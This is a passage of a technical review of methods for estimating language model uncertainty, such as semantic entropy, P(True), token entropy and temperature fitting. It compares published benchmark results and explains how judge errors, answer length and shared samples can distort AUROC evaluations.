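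The improvement was less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. With Mistral on TriviaQA, the calibration error was slightly higher after fitting (0.064) than at the setting labelled 0.5 (0.062). With Llama on Natural Questions, fitting lowered the AUROC of the Gibbs confidence from 0.739 to 0.709.

More complicated adjustments did no better. One used a small neural network to set a different temperature for each token, and another rescaled and shifted the score of every token in the vocabulary. Both had calibration errors of about 0.315 with Qwen on Natural Questions. The researchers argue that these methods use their flexibility to predict filler words, while a single temperature has to suit the whole answer.

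The labels on the two fixed temperatures are hard to reconcile with the results. Qwen answered about 33% of Natural Questions correctly. A model can't be underconfident by more than its accuracy, so a calibration error of 0.487 almost certainly means it was overconfident. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 should make the samples agree more and so worsen the overconfidence, yet the error in the table is much smaller.

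Swapped labels would explain this, as would code that multiplied the scores by the temperature instead of dividing by it. In either case, the higher temperature would actually have worked better, as it did for semantic entropy in the GPT-3.5 tests. We can't tell from the published tables whether either error occurred, so they are poor evidence for preferring 0.5 to 1. The advantage of fitting doesn't depend on which label is right.

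The same study compared two ways of choosing the scored answer. The table uses an answer from the most confident cluster, and the researchers marked it right if any of up to four cluster members was correct. When they scored a separate greedy answer instead, the entropy AUROCs on TriviaQA were 0.755, 0.833 and 0.849, in the same order as in the table. The choice therefore had little effect on the comparison between temperatures on that dataset. It mattered more on SQuAD, where the AUROC after fitting was 0.707 with the greedy answer and 0.780 with the cluster answer.

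Fitting the temperature requires correct answers to similar questions and access to the probabilities the model assigns to a given text. The researchers fitted a new temperature for every model and dataset. Their main comparison includes only two fixed temperatures, so it doesn't show that fitting works better than trying several temperatures on labelled questions and keeping the best.

### Searching for different meanings

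Raising the temperature is an inefficient way to find alternative answers, because it makes every token more random, including those that don't affect the meaning. In *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) instead replace tokens that do affect the meaning. In their example, "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes the meaning, while replacing "proposed" with "introduced" does not.

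The method starts from one ordinary answer and uses an entailment model to find the best places to change it:

1. The program gives the entailment model two copies of the answer, which it should judge to entail each other.
2. It calculates how each token's embedding would have to change for the verdict to become "contradiction". Tokens with a large effect get a high attribution score.
3. For each possible replacement, a substitution score measures how closely the change in embedding matches that direction.
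4. An importance score records how probable the language model considers the replacement at that point, to avoid absurd alternatives.
5. The program makes a replacement that scores well, and the language model writes the rest of the answer from there.

Answers found this way are not a fair sample of what the model would normally produce, so counting them directly would exaggerate the uncertainty. The method corrects for this with importance sampling, which weights each answer by p/q, where p is the model's probability of giving the answer and q is the probability that the search produces it.

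In the birthplace example, the model gives Marseille a probability of 0.1, so ten samples would miss it about 35% of the time. If a search produced Marseille half the time, ten samples would miss it only about 0.1% of the time. Weighting each Marseille answer by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, would keep its expected share at 10%.

Aichberger and colleagues report that their method predicted errors in question answering better than existing methods, with less computation. Temperature still affects the calculation through p. The method also needs token probabilities and a way to make the model continue from a chosen token, so it can't be used with services that return only finished text.

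### When users can't set the temperature

If a service fixes the temperature, users can still draw repeated answers at that setting and calculate discrete semantic entropy or self-consistency. The main risk is that the answers vary too little, so many questions tie at zero uncertainty. A second signal such as verbalized confidence can break those ties, as it did in Del and colleagues' tests at the developers' recommended temperatures.

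Another option is to vary the question. For Inv-Entropy, Song and colleagues had ChatGPT write nine paraphrases of each question, then asked all ten versions five times each. The score compares similarities among the questions with similarities among the answers:

1. The program picks one answer to each version and measures how similar each pair of answers is. It does the same for the questions.
2. It turns the similarities into probabilities of moving from one item to another, with similar items more likely.
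3. Starting from the answer to version i, it takes one step among the answers and one among the questions. The chance of ending at version i is p_i.
4. The score is −sum_i p_i ln p_i, averaged over 30 random selections of answers.

Suppose each of the ten questions has a 0.2 chance of leading back to itself and an equal chance of leading to each of the others. If all the answers are the same, every p_i is 0.1 and the score is 2.30. If the answers are all completely different, the first step never leaves its starting point, so every p_i is 0.2 and the score is 3.22.

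Inv-Entropy's AUROC was already high at a temperature of 0.3, where semantic entropy was close to chance, so rephrasing the question seems to produce useful variation that sampling alone misses. But the method uses 50 answers per question, plus the paraphrases. With one answer per version of the question, its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.743, compared with 0.788 for the full method in the same test. A paraphrase can also change the question's meaning, in which case different answers may be correct.

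Song and colleagues also propose judging uncertainty scores by how often they rise with temperature, which requires no reference answers. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.4, Inv-Entropy rose on 93% of TriviaQA questions and semantic entropy on 26%. This test is a poor substitute for checking scores against correctness, because a score equal to the temperature would get 100%.

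## Comparative tests of the estimators against correctness

Papers that introduce an uncertainty score usually test it against a few older ones, on models and questions the researchers chose themselves. Three comparisons from 2026 are broader, and a different score performed best in each.

### One ranking from seven measures

Ou and colleagues ran the widest test, with 21 methods, five models and three tasks. Four of the models are small (Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion). The fifth, DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion parameters, but they treated it as a closed model and tried only seven methods on it, all of which need only the text.

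The tasks were TriviaQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (164 short Python programming problems, graded by running the code). The small models did each task twice, once answering directly and once writing out their reasoning first. Sixteen of the methods work in either format, and five are designed for written reasoning. The description of the experiment omits the number of samples per question and the temperature, so its results are hard to compare with those of the temperature studies.

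The degree score and the eigenvalue sum came first overall in both formats, averaged over seven measures and the four small models. Only one of those measures is AUROC. Three are calibration errors, and the other three improve when an estimator ranks answers well but also depend on how often the model is right.

Two of those last three measures are nearly equivalent. Both are areas under a rejection curve, one computed from the accuracy of the remaining answers and the other from their error rate. The two areas add up to almost exactly 100% throughout the results, so the overall ranking in effect counts one measure twice.

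A score can have a low calibration error without helping to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. When Qwen3-4B had to answer GSM8K problems directly, it got only about 4% right. Eccentricity had a calibration error of 0.08 and degree had one of 0.73, although their AUROCs of 0.47 and 0.52 were both close to chance. Eccentricity's error was low only because it gave low confidence to nearly every answer and nearly every answer was wrong.

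Eccentricity's results also look faulty. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was between 0.26 and 0.37 for direct answers from the small models, and between 0.19 and 0.22 with reasoning. The most likely cause seems to be a reversed sign, as with kernel language entropy in Song and colleagues' test, because Lin and colleagues found eccentricity among the best scores on the same dataset. With the sign corrected, its AUROC with reasoning would be about 0.8.

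### Reversals between models

The average also hides how much the best method depends on the model. These are AUROCs for direct answers on TriviaQA:

| Score | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, eigenvalue sum | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 | – |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
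| Sequence likelihood | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.60 | – |
| P(True) | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.49 | – |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 | – |

With Llama-3.2-3B, the eigenvalue sum reached an AUROC of 0.836 and sequence likelihood only 0.597. With Qwen3-4B, sequence likelihood did better, at 0.847 against 0.757. P(True) was the best of all sixteen methods for Qwen3-4B but no better than chance for Llama-3.2-3B. Someone who picked the eigenvalue sum for Qwen3-4B because of its overall rank would lose 0.10 of AUROC and have to generate extra samples.

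Ou and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is better than Llama 3.2 at judging its own answers. That fits the P(True) results but doesn't explain the gap in sequence likelihood, which is computed without asking the model to judge its answer. Llama's wording may vary more, which could explain that gap, but the published results aren't enough to test this.

The DeepSeek-V3 column is the closest here to a test on a large model, and its results are discouraging. Counting the clusters gave almost the same AUROC as the eigenvalue sum, which suggests that the useful information was mostly whether all the samples agreed. If a score recorded only that, an AUROC of 0.57 would mean that disagreement was about 15 percentage points more common among wrong answers than among right ones. A large model that gives the same wrong answer every time would produce this result.

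Ou and colleagues found that the larger model in each family had lower average uncertainty, called this an empirical scaling law, and concluded that larger models tend to be better calibrated. Two model sizes per family are weak evidence for a scaling law. Lower uncertainty also doesn't imply better calibration, because a model can become more consistent without becoming equally more accurate.

### Mathematics without reasoning, and code

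Semantic entropy predicted Qwen3-4B's correctness at close to chance level on the other two tasks, with an AUROC of 0.511 on GSM8K answered directly and 0.471 on HumanEval.

On GSM8K, the model was mostly guessing. A model that answers every problem by picking at random from 25 plausible numbers will be right 4% of the time, but its samples will be just as scattered on the problems where its scored answer is right as on the rest. No measure of disagreement can then separate right guesses from wrong ones. Disagreement can predict correctness only if the model can solve some of the problems.

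Low accuracy also makes the AUROC imprecise. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 problems, so an accuracy of 4% would leave only about 50 right answers to compare with the wrong ones. The published margin on the AUROC of 0.511 is ±0.034.

HumanEval has only 164 problems, of which Qwen3-4B solved about 110, and the margin on the 0.471 is ±0.040. The true value could be 0.5 or even 0.55, so the result doesn't show that semantic entropy is worse than chance on code. It does rule out a value as high as the 0.75 that semantic entropy reached with the same model on TriviaQA.

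Clustering is also a problem with code. One program may compute an average with a loop and another with a built-in function, and an entailment model trained on English sentences has no sound basis for deciding that they do the same thing. Changing "<" to "<=" can break a program while leaving its text almost identical. It would be fairer to run the programs on the same inputs and group them by output.

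The GSM8K comparison has a fault of its own. For Qwen3-4B's direct answers, the area under the rejection curve was 31% for verbalized confidence and 38% for P(True), but between 3% and 6% for every other method. If a share a of the answers is right, even a perfect ranking can only reach

a × (1 − ln a)

which is about 17% when a is 0.04. The two methods must therefore have scored different and more accurate answers, perhaps because their prompts left the model room to work. Their AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.64 on this task can't be compared with the 0.51 for semantic entropy.

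### The same tasks with written reasoning

Letting the models reason changed the results more than switching between most of the scores did. These are average AUROCs over the four small models, calculated from the published results:

| Score | TriviaQA, direct | TriviaQA, reasoning | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, reasoning | HumanEval, direct | HumanEval, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue sum | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
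| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| BSDetector | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

With reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 4% to 83%, and the eigenvalue sum's AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.88. Ou and colleagues report a 33% average improvement in ranking for GSM8K. That figure overstates how much reasoning improved the uncertainty scores themselves, because the area under the rejection curve rises with accuracy even if the ranking gets no better.

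Methods that compare answers gained most. On trivia with Qwen3-4B, sequence likelihood fell from 0.85 to 0.65 and P(True) from 0.86 to 0.70, while the eigenvalue sum, which had trailed both, reached 0.88. The likelihood of a reasoned answer depends on the wording of every step, which varies in length and style for reasons unrelated to the conclusion.

BSDetector, which combines agreement among the samples with the model's assessment of its own answer, predicted correctness best on GSM8K with reasoning for all four small models, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.93. This fits Del and colleagues' finding that agreement and stated confidence work better together in mathematics. But BSDetector was close to chance on TriviaQA with both Llama models, where the self-assessment was poor and evidently made the combined score worse.

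Semantic entropy gained less from reasoning than the other estimators, and clustering alone can't explain why. On GSM8K with reasoning, the number of clusters had an average AUROC of 0.80, against 0.69 for semantic entropy. The two methods use different matching rules, and the likelihood weighting in semantic entropy could also make its estimates much worse if the program didn't normalise for length. For example, if the tokens in two 200-token chains of reasoning had typical probabilities of 0.90 and 0.91, the second chain would get about nine times the weight of the first because of a difference unrelated to the answer.

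The five methods made for reasoning did worst, with AUROCs between 0.30 and 0.56 on TriviaQA. Four are versions of CoT-UQ, which scores the reasoning steps along with the answer, and the fifth, Topo-UQ, compares the structure of several explanations. Ou and colleagues suspect that these methods are sensitive to the task, response format and implementation details, so the result may not hold in the settings the methods were designed for.

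Reasoning didn't rescue any method on code. Semantic entropy fell to about 0.41 for three of the four models.

### One token against sixteen samples

A cheaper signal beat semantic entropy in a test by Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*. Their main purpose was to test a method of their own, but they included two baselines that use a single unmodified model. One is the entropy of the probabilities for the first token of the answer, which takes one step of computation. The other is semantic entropy from 16 samples at a temperature of 0.8. Both predict whether the same greedy answer is right. These are the AUROCs for Gemma-2-9B:

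| Dataset | First-token entropy | Semantic entropy, entailment | Semantic entropy, other grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.786 | 0.709 | 0.646 |
| TriviaQA with a source passage | 0.850 | 0.811 | 0.736 |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.722 |
| OpenBookQA (multiple choice) | 0.866 | 0.535 | 0.668 |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple choice) | 0.762 | 0.530 | 0.633 |

The last column groups free-text answers by the similarity of their embeddings and multiple-choice answers by their letter. The multiple-choice rows isolate the effect of the clustering method because the samples are the same. Grouping them by letter instead of by entailment raised the AUROC from 0.535 to 0.668 on OpenBookQA and from 0.530 to 0.633 on ARC-Challenge, since an entailment model is unsuited to deciding whether "A" and "B" are the same answer.

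Even with the right grouping, sampling predicted correctness much less well than first-token entropy did. For example, suppose a model gives its preferred letter a probability of 0.97 on one question and 0.999 on another, with one rival letter in each case. Sixteen samples at a temperature of 0.8 would all agree about 81% of the time on the first question and almost always on the second, so the entropy estimated from samples would usually be zero for both. First-token entropy is 0.13 nats for the first and 0.01 for the second. Manchingal and colleagues report that semantic entropy was zero on most prompts.

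The differences on free text are less certain, because each of those tests used only 250 questions. The gap of 0.006 on TriviaQA without a passage is too small to be meaningful. When a system withheld the most uncertain 20% of answers, semantic entropy even did slightly better on both versions of TriviaQA. Without the passage, accuracy on the remaining 200 answers was 75.0% with semantic entropy and 73.5% with the other estimator, a difference of three answers.

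First-token entropy also has the weakness that uncertainty about capitalisation can raise it. The paper's example is a question about what families make for Diwali, to which the right answer is "special holiday meals". Five fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B gave answers with the same meaning, but the probability they assigned to the first token "special" ranged from 0.03 to 0.94, largely because some gave more probability to a capitalised version. A model that splits its probability between "special" and "Special" will have high first-token entropy even if both lead to the right answer.

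The team's own method deals with this by comparing meanings across several versions of the model:

1. Train five adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an unchanged base model. Each has different settings and a different resample of the training questions.
2. Generate possible answers and record the probability that each adapter gives to each one.
3. Group the answers by meaning, letting two answers share a group only if all five adapters judge them equivalent.
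4. For each meaning, take the lowest and highest total probability across the adapters. Add to the highest any probability that belongs to answers the search never wrote out.
5. Give a single answer only if its lowest probability exceeds the highest probability of every other meaning and is at least as large as the probability of the unwritten answers.

One minus the lowest probability serves as an uncertainty score. On multiple choice, most of its lead over the single-model scores comes from the trained adapters, since the entropy of their averaged probabilities did equally well. On free-text questions, its AUROC was 0.844 for CoQA and 0.833 for TriviaQA without a passage, which is 0.04 and 0.06 higher than with the averaged probabilities. The comparison is unfair to semantic entropy, which needs no training data, while the adapters learned from each dataset's own training questions or,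 for ARC-Challenge, from a similar set.

### Answer length and model size

The third comparison explains some of these contradictions. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, tested 12 open models that answer questions about images, from the InternVL and Qwen-VL families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The models gave their scored answers at a temperature of 0.1 and ten samples at a temperature of 1, and GPT-4o marked the scored answers. These are AUROCs averaged over the models:

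| Score | Short answers | Sentences | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy, T = 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Highest token entropy, T = 1 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Token entropy has to be measured in a separate run at the higher temperature, because a low temperature pushes it close to zero. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at T = 1, the second has a probability of 0.0002 at T = 0.1, and the entropy drops from 0.61 nats to 0.002. With the extra run, token entropy nearly matched the best method on short answers, with two passes through the model instead of eleven.

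Answer length affects how well the estimators predict correctness, even when the questions stay the same. The test includes the MM-Vet dataset twice, once with an instruction to give only the final answer and once with an instruction to answer in detail. Accuracy hardly changed (55.4% and 54.6%), but the score for token entropy at T = 1 fell from 0.74 to 0.57, while the score for P(True) rose from 0.63 to 0.73. A single uncertain token can decide whether a one-word answer is right, but it matters much less in a paragraph. P(True) does worse on short answers because a single word gives the model little to evaluate.

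Kernel language entropy outperformed semantic entropy most clearly on the short version of MM-Vet, scoring 0.81 against 0.71. Both estimators used the same samples and entailment judgments, so the gain comes from how they convert those judgments into a number. On this dataset, the ten samples formed between five and six clusters on average, which left strict clustering with less information for ranking the questions.

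P(True) was the only one of the three leading methods that improved steadily with model size. Its average AUROC across all tests was 0.66 at 2 billion parameters, 0.71 at 7 to 8 billion and 0.75 at 26 to 72 billion, while kernel language entropy stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. On long answers from the largest group of models, P(True) reached 0.76, compared with 0.70 to 0.73 for the methods that compare samples.

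That result applies only to long answers, which came from just 278 questions. Over all answer lengths, P(True) clearly beat kernel language entropy for one of the four largest models, Qwen3-VL-32B (0.75 against 0.68). For the other three, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other. So the main advantage of having a large model judge its own answer seems to be that it takes about a fifth of the compute of sampling, rather than better prediction of correctness.

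Verbalized confidence didn't improve in the same way. In 81% of the readable replies, the models stated the highest possible confidence whether or not they were right. About 10% of the replies didn't follow the requested format. Del and colleagues got far better results from models that reason at length first.

Seifi and colleagues also measured the share of questions a system could answer while keeping its error rate at or below 20%. A system with accuracy a and a perfect ranking could give all its correct answers and add wrong ones until they made up a fifth of the answers given, for a share of a/0.8. This limit is 78% of questions for short answers and 70% for long answers, while the best single method reached 51% and 36%. With an AUROC around 0.75, a system can therefore decline many questions that it would have answered correctly.

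The researchers then combined the methods by answer length, using token entropy at T = 1 for answers of up to five words and P(True) for longer ones. This matched the 0.74 average AUROC of kernel language entropy. When they also asked the model again, allowing it to say "unknown", and flagged every answer where it did, the average rose to 0.79 with three passes instead of eleven. They chose the combination after seeing which method did best at each length on the same benchmarks, so it may do less well on new ones.

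### Where each estimator has worked

None of these three comparisons includes a leading commercial model from 2026. Pawar and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, which is closer to current systems. None of the three comparisons evaluates nearest-neighbour entropy, directional concentration or Inv-Entropy, so these estimators still lack a test of this kind.

The figures in the table are AUROCs. The last column shows what each estimator missed in the three comparisons.

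| Estimator | Separated right from wrong | Near or below chance | Untested in the three comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA, 0.70–0.86 (Ou and colleagues); full sentences, 0.79 (Farquhar and colleagues) | Most code; GSM8K answered directly by Qwen3; multiple choice with entailment clustering (Manchingal and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Degree, eigenvalue sum | TriviaQA with small models, 0.70–0.88; GSM8K with reasoning, 0.67–0.88 | Code from Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V3 | Image questions, long answers |
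| Kernel language entropy | Image questions, 0.68–0.76 (Seifi and colleagues) | TriviaQA in Song and colleagues' test, probably from a reversed sign | Text-only questions |
| SelfCheckGPT | TriviaQA with small models, 0.65–0.85; GPT-3 biographies (Manakul and colleagues) | Most code; TriviaQA with DeepSeek-V3 | Image questions |
| Self-consistency | Mathematics and multiple choice with reasoning models, 0.63–0.79 (Del and colleagues) | – | All three |
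| BSDetector | GSM8K with reasoning, 0.71–0.93 | TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 | Image questions |
| Sequence likelihood | TriviaQA answered directly by Qwen3-4B, 0.85 | Code from Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Token entropy | Short answers and multiple choice from Gemma 2, 0.73–0.87; short image answers at T = 1, 0.75 | Long image answers, even at T = 1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| P(True) | TriviaQA answered directly by Qwen3-4B, 0.86; long image answers from large models, 0.76 | TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 | DeepSeek-V3 |
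| Verbalized confidence | Reasoning models, 0.69–0.81 (Del and colleagues) | TriviaQA and GSM8K with Llama-3.2-3B | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Convex hull area | No result | No result | All three; Catak and Kuzlu did not mark answers either |

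## How tests against correctness can mislead

An AUROC depends on the quality of the estimator, but also on which answers the tester compares, how those answers are marked right or wrong, and what else the uncertainty score and the marks have in common.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, illustrate the first problem with two questions that a model answers ten times each. The model gets the first question right nine times and the second once. Every answer to the first question receives a confidence score of 1, and every answer to the second receives 0.

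The model has given ten right and ten wrong answers in all, which make 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer:

- In 81 pairs, one of the nine right answers to the first question meets one of the nine wrong answers to the second. The right answer has the higher confidence.
- In 18 pairs, both answers are to the same question and have the same score.
- In one pair, the only right answer to the second question meets the only wrong answer to the first, and the order is reversed.

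Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.9. Within each question, all nine pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

Semantic entropy, the eigenvalue sum and other scores calculated once per question can flag questions that are hard for the model, but they can't pick the right answer from several answers to the same question. That requires a score for each answer, such as degree or token probability. Most of the tests in earlier sections mark only one answer per question, so AUROC compares right and wrong answers to different questions. A high AUROC in these tests is no evidence that a score can choose between answers to the same question.

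Zhou and colleagues tested how well token-level certainty, rather than disagreement among samples, separates right from wrong responses, both across questions and within a single question. They ran five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. One of their four measures was the gap in raw score between the most probable token and the twentieth most probable, averaged over the whole response. The right response had the larger gap 80% of the time when it was paired with a wrong response to a different question, but only 58% of the time when both answered the same question. Because 99% of the pairs came from different questions, the pooled AUROC was 0.799, which barely reflects the weaker same-question result.

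Part of the contrast comes from questions that a model always or never gets right, which are easy to tell apart. In another test, Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of questions, and the question the model answered more accurately also had the higher average certainty in 74% of pairs. That fell to 67% when they kept only questions with both right and wrong responses. The AUROC within those questions averaged 0.615, and the remaining difference between 67% and 0.615 could be due to chance.

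The two kinds of information also appeared at different points in the response. The first 1,000 tokens already showed which questions were hard for the model, while evidence about a particular response was stronger near the end. The researchers used the opening tokens to decide how many responses to draw and the last 500 to weight the votes. This method was 79.5% accurate, compared with 78.7% for a plain majority vote over 256 responses, and used 18% as many tokens as that vote. Most of the benefit was the saved computation, which came from the information about difficulty.

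### Errors in marking

Few researchers can mark thousands of answers by hand. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 used an automated judge (a program or language model that marks answers). Only 14 of those 61 checked the judge's marks against human marks.

Random marking errors do limited harm. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for a judge that reverses each mark with probability p:

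measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If half the answers are right and 10% of the correctness labels are reversed, an estimator with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.74, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 has a measured AUROC of 0.66. Both values move towards 0.5, but the better estimator still scores higher.

Grading errors distort AUROC more when the model is very accurate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right, and the judge mismarks 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The group marked wrong then contains 90 right answers and 90 wrong ones, and a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as about 0.65.

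Errors that are related to the uncertainty score can change the ranking of estimators. Ilia and Aziz had people mark answers from four small Llama and Qwen models to 100 TriviaQA questions and 200 AmbigQA questions, half of them ambiguous. They then ranked seven estimators by AUROC, using the human marks and a range of automated judges. They grouped the judges by F1, which is high only if a judge accepts most right answers and few wrong ones. These are average AUROCs over the 12 combinations of model and question set, calculated from the published results:

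| Marks | Truly best estimator | Truly worst estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Good judges (F1 above 0.7) | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Poor judges (F1 below 0.3) | 0.65 | 0.70 |

With poor judges, the worst estimator looks better than the best one. Random errors can't explain this, because they would lower the 0.58 towards 0.5.

Results varied widely around these averages. For Llama-3.1-8B on the ambiguous questions, P(True) was the best estimator, with an AUROC of 0.79, but its AUROC averaged only 0.42 with poor judges. In four of the 12 combinations, poor judges raised the best estimator's AUROC. Each combination had only 100 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

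A judge's F1 was only a rough guide to how well it reproduced the human ranking of estimators. Even judges with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9 differed in this. When a judge marks a right answer wrong, an estimator looks worse than it is if it had high confidence in that answer, and better than it is if it had low confidence. Two judges that make the same number of mistakes can therefore rank the estimators differently, depending on which answers they get wrong.

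Researchers can also make a method look better, deliberately or not, through their choice of judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each of 14 scores finished in the top three, first using an average over several language-model judges and then using whichever marking method suited that score best. The lowest token probability in an answer went from finishing in the top three 13% of the time to 50%. Answer length, included as a simple baseline, went from 31% to 56%.

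One recommendation is to calculate the AUROC separately with several judges and average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC could reach 0.04, as large as many of the differences between published methods. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that two judge models labelled one dataset differently, but that the disagreement didn't affect the results for the estimators.

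### Answer length

When marking errors correlate with uncertainty scores, a common reason is that both depend on the length of the answer. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested eight estimators with seven ways of marking answers, on four models and four datasets, and found that several estimators and several marking methods depended on length.

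One popular marking method uses ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure described earlier. It combines the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer (recall) with the share of the model's words that appear in the reference (precision). If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1. "She was born in Paris" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/5, so it scores 0.33. Many studies accept only answers that score at least 0.5, so they would mark this one wrong.

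The probability of a whole answer tends to fall with length. If a correct answer is marked wrong because it is long, its length can also give it a high uncertainty score, and the test then counts that score as a success for the estimator.

A judge biased against long answers can make length look like a much better predictor of correctness than it is. Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and 60% of each group are right. Length doesn't predict correctness here, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If a judge marks the short answers correctly but rejects every long one, it accepts 30 short answers and rejects 20 short and 50 long ones. That makes 2,100 pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. The accepted answer is shorter in 1,500 of them, and the other 600 are ties, which count as half, so length appears to have an AUROC of 0.86.

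Santilli and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Answer length alone was competitive with proper uncertainty estimators when answers were marked by word overlap or embeddings, but it ranked last when language models marked them. On 450 answers, each marked by four people, the language-model judges agreed best with the human marks. Kuhn and colleagues' 2023 tests also used word overlap, but many of their answers were only a few words long, and the word-overlap marks agreed well with their hand checks. Word overlap is riskier when models answer in sentences, as they did in Santilli and colleagues' tests.

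Recall on its own doesn't penalise long answers, but it would accept "Paris or Lyon" as correct. If the same language model marks the answers and supplies the uncertainty score, its mistakes may affect both.

Sometimes longer answers really are more likely to be wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers tended to be longer even when a language model did the marking, and that length alone often matched or beat more elaborate methods. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* reports that, for one model on one dataset, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses contained hallucinations, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Santilli and colleagues asked for a single brief sentence, so the answers may have varied too little in length for length to be a useful sign of error.

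Removing every effect of length could therefore discard real evidence. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tests a confidence score based on the first token. It uses a partial correlation to measure how closely the score follows length after removing the part that correctness explains. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects, this control shrank the correlation from between −0.13 and −0.16 to between −0.02 and −0.04, so correctness accounted for nearly all of it. On TriviaQA, the correlation stayed at about −0.17 for two of the three models, which suggests that their scores partly tracked length itself. *U-Space* (2026) reports its results both with and without a control for length, so readers can see how much the results depend on it.

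### When the score and the label share samples

Cochran's *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) shows how a score and a correctness label can become linked through the samples. The study repeats an experiment by Zhao, who proposed checking a model's uncertainty after each step of its reasoning. At each step, the model finishes the problem five times, and the program calculates the entropy of the five answers. Zhao found that a steady fall in entropy predicted a right answer, but the size of the total fall did not.

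Cochran registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before running the main experiment, which covered four open models and the full test sets of GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. A fall in entropy at every step again predicted correctness. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy with such a fall was 9.6 percentage points higher on GSM8K and 27.5 points higher on MATH-500. The size of the total fall was almost uncorrelated with correctness on GSM8K (−0.02) but clearly correlated with it on MATH-500 (0.41).

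In an analysis outside the registered plan, the entropy at the last step had a higher AUROC than the steady-fall test for all eight combinations of model and dataset. But this entropy was calculated from the last five samples, and the scored answer was the majority answer among those same five.

An example shows why this matters. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly and a 40% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. If someone draws five samples many times, the majority answer is right with these frequencies:

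| Split among the five samples | Majority answer right | Separate answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 88% | 60% |
| 4–1 | 77% | 60% |
| 3–2 | 60% | 60% |

The question and the model are the same in every row. When the samples happen to include more correct answers than usual, the entropy is lower and the majority answer is more likely to be right. Entropy therefore predicts the correctness of the majority answer better than that of a separate answer.

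In an extra run with Qwen2.5-7B, Cochran had kept the full text for 100 MATH-500 problems, and relabelled them using the answer in the original chain of reasoning. The new labels matched the old ones on 85% of the problems. The AUROC of the final entropy fell from 0.772 to 0.698, while those of the steady-fall test (0.541) and the number of times entropy rose (0.660) didn't change. The correlation with the total fall dropped only from 0.350 to 0.315, so shared samples don't explain most of that result. The check covers one model and one dataset, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

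Sharing samples is reasonable if the finished system will return the majority answer, as in Del and colleagues' tests. The higher AUROC then fairly measures how well agreement predicts whether the answer the user sees is correct, but it misleads a reader who takes it as evidence about a single response.

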